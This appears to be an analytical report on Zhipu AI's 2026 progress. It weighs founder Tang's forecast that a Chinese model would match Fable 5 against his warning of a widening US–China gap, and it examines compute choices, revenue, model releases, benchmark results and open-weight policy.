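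*Shares soar as Zhipu AI and Iluvatar CoreX launch secondary placements* (Cao, 2026) reports that Zhipu was seeking HK$31.4 billion from investors on 9 July. That is about seven times what it had raised in January. Tang made his forecast about three weeks before this share sale, in a four-word reply without supporting evidence. The forecast deserves less weight than his warning, which he gave in a prepared speech and which was less flattering to his company.

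### Whether the forecast contradicts the warning

The forecast and the January warning that the gap may be widening can both be true. The forecast was about how soon a Chinese model would match Fable 5, an existing American model, and the American companies keep improving while China catches up with it.

If a Chinese model matched Fable 5 on the last day of 2026, it would trail it by a little under seven months. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, so Tang was predicting roughly the usual lag and Musk a slightly longer one. Neither predicted that China would match the best American model of the time.

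If the American frontier rose by 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, it would be about 8 points beyond Fable 5 by the end of December. The gap was about that size on the day of Tang's warning, so his forecast could come true without the score gap narrowing. If the frontier rose by 20 points a year, the gap would widen to about 11 points.

The time lag is a stricter test. On the day of the January warning, China was about five or almost nine months behind, depending on the data. If that lag never shrank afterwards, a Chinese model would take at least that long to match Fable 5.

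If the lag started at five months, it could grow to six and a half by December and a Chinese model would still match Fable 5 within the year. The gap would have widened all year, and both Tang's January warning and his forecast would have been right. If the lag started at nine months, it would have to shrink for his forecast to come true, because a nine-month lag would mean no Chinese model matched Fable 5 before March 2027. A shrinking lag wouldn't refute the January warning either, since he said only that the gap might be widening at the time.

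The gap between public models later shrank, and Tang may have changed his view because Chinese models improved, but he didn't explain the change.

The two statements are even easier to reconcile when unreleased models are counted. In February, Anthropic's staff were using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, whose final version scored about as high as Fable 5. A Chinese model that matched Fable 5 at the end of December would be ten months behind that early version. Tang could therefore expect China to match Fable 5 soon and still believe that it was further behind than public rankings suggested.

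### How Zhipu used its limited compute

In January, Zhipu finished training the base model for its GLM-5 series, with about 745 billion parameters. The company reused this model for GLM-5.1, 5.2 and 5.3, which improved mainly through post-training (further training of a finished base model). By August, investors were asking whether post-training was all Zhipu could do.

On a results call on 31 August, Tang responded to criticism that Zhipu could only do post-training (可, 2026, *智谱回应“只会后训练”质疑*). He said that Zhipu had decided in January to keep its base model for more than half a year. He also said that Chinese developers generally trained on 30 to 50 trillion tokens, and that a larger model would bring limited gains with that amount of data. He added that the best model size to train with limited compute was open to debate.

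His answer is plausible, but it also shows how a shortage of chips shaped the company's choices. A developer with far more chips could enlarge its base model and expand its post-training at the same time. Zhipu's chairman, Liu Debing, acknowledged that once post-training reached its limit, further growth would have to come from the base model. The company was already working on a larger base model.

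Zhipu's customers were also using more of its compute. Revenue from its online platform rose 28-fold from a year earlier to RMB825 million in the first half of 2026, which was 86.5 per cent of total revenue. Most of Zhipu's business now ran on chips it had to provide itself instead of on its customers' machines, so it faced the problem Lin Junyang had described at Alibaba.

Chinese-made chips eased the problem. Zhipu told investors that it was using about 100,000 of them to answer requests, and that its cost per token had fallen by 80 per cent since the start of the year. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, ran entirely on Chinese chips. Using them to answer requests leaves more of the company's other chips for research. Zhipu's figures covered only answering requests, so they don't show that Chinese chips can train a flagship model, which is harder.

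Zhipu had also begun to try what Tang suspected Anthropic of doing. 可 reports that its models were playing against themselves to generate data, which other models checked before Zhipu used it for training. Tang said that Zhipu would aim for "self-evolution" with GLM-6.0, and that the biggest difficulty was getting a model to stop and to correct itself at the right times. He had described the same difficulty in his essay.

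The company's later models were strongest in the skills it trained for most:

| Model | Date in 2026 | Main result Zhipu reported | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | Close to Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Released under an open licence |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | Completion rate on its own coding test up more than 50% on GLM-5.2 | Promised "soon" |
| GLM-5.4 | 23 November | Comparable to models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters | Promised after a safety check |

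GLM-5.3 also beat Claude Mythos 5 on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, but ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026) adds that it fell behind on other security tests. GLM-5.1's results in the spring were similarly mixed. Zhipu reported that it beat Claude Opus 4.6 on CyberGym, 68.7 to 66.6, but scored 86 per cent on difficult science questions, compared with 94 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

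GLM-5.4 is Zhipu's first flagship model to use the Loop Transformer, a new architecture that runs the same group of layers several times. This lets the model do more calculation without storing more parameters. Tang had called for new architectures in January, and this one may suit China, which is short of advanced memory. But 송 (2026), in *즈푸 GLM-5.4, 7,500억 파라미터로 2조~3조급 성능 주장…수치는 30B 모델뿐*, points out that Zhipu gave figures only for a test model with 30 billion parameters, not for GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion.

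### Whether Zhipu stayed open

In July, Tang defended releasing models openly. *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026) describes an internal memo in which Tang argued that safety comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight rather than technological barriers. This fits his January speech, in which he criticized complacency about open releases but did not object to the releases themselves.

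Popa cites a Reuters report that Chinese officials were considering limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced open models. Such limits would make Chinese models harder for foreigners to test. They would also weaken the contrast that Tang's warning relied on between open Chinese models and closed American ones.

Zhipu kept releasing weights, but paying users began to get new models first. Subscribers got GLM-5.3 in August, and Epoch AI was listing it as an open-weight model by October. GLM-5.4 reached subscribers on 23 November. Zhipu had not yet published benchmark results, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). Other developers got access on 2 December at the previous model's price, as IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026) reported. Zhipu's best model was therefore also closed for at least a few weeks, although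 anyone with a subscription could test it.

### Whether China has matched Fable 5

Tang's forecast was about China, so a model from any Chinese company can fulfil it. Fortune described the lead among Chinese companies as changing hands repeatedly during the year, and by the autumn Moonshot held it.

The forecast had probably come true by October, at least on the Artificial Analysis index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher there than Claude Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, the model Tang was asked about. Unless Fable 5.1 was weaker than Fable 5, a Chinese model had passed Fable 5 less than five months after Fable 5's release, sooner than Musk had estimated.

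But that index favours the main strengths of Moonshot's models. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Kimi K3 was 4.5 points behind Fable 5 in July. At its usual improvement of 13.8 points a year, Moonshot would have closed that gap in about four months, by mid-November. K3 was above the longer trend for Chinese models, so that trend gave a later date of early 2027, as Musk had said. Tang's forecast is therefore more likely to be right if K3's improvement was lasting and not partly due to which skills the tests covered.

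Held-out tests favour Musk. Open-weight models lagged by eight to ten months in the analysis of 17 benchmarks. With the same lag, they would match Fable 5 on held-out tests between February and April 2027, though the lag may have shrunk since that analysis.

Zhipu's newest model, GLM-5.4, doesn't settle the matter, because comparing it with models of 2 to 3 trillion parameters doesn't show how it would do against Fable 5. Meanwhile the American companies had released stronger models, and by early December Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best of them.
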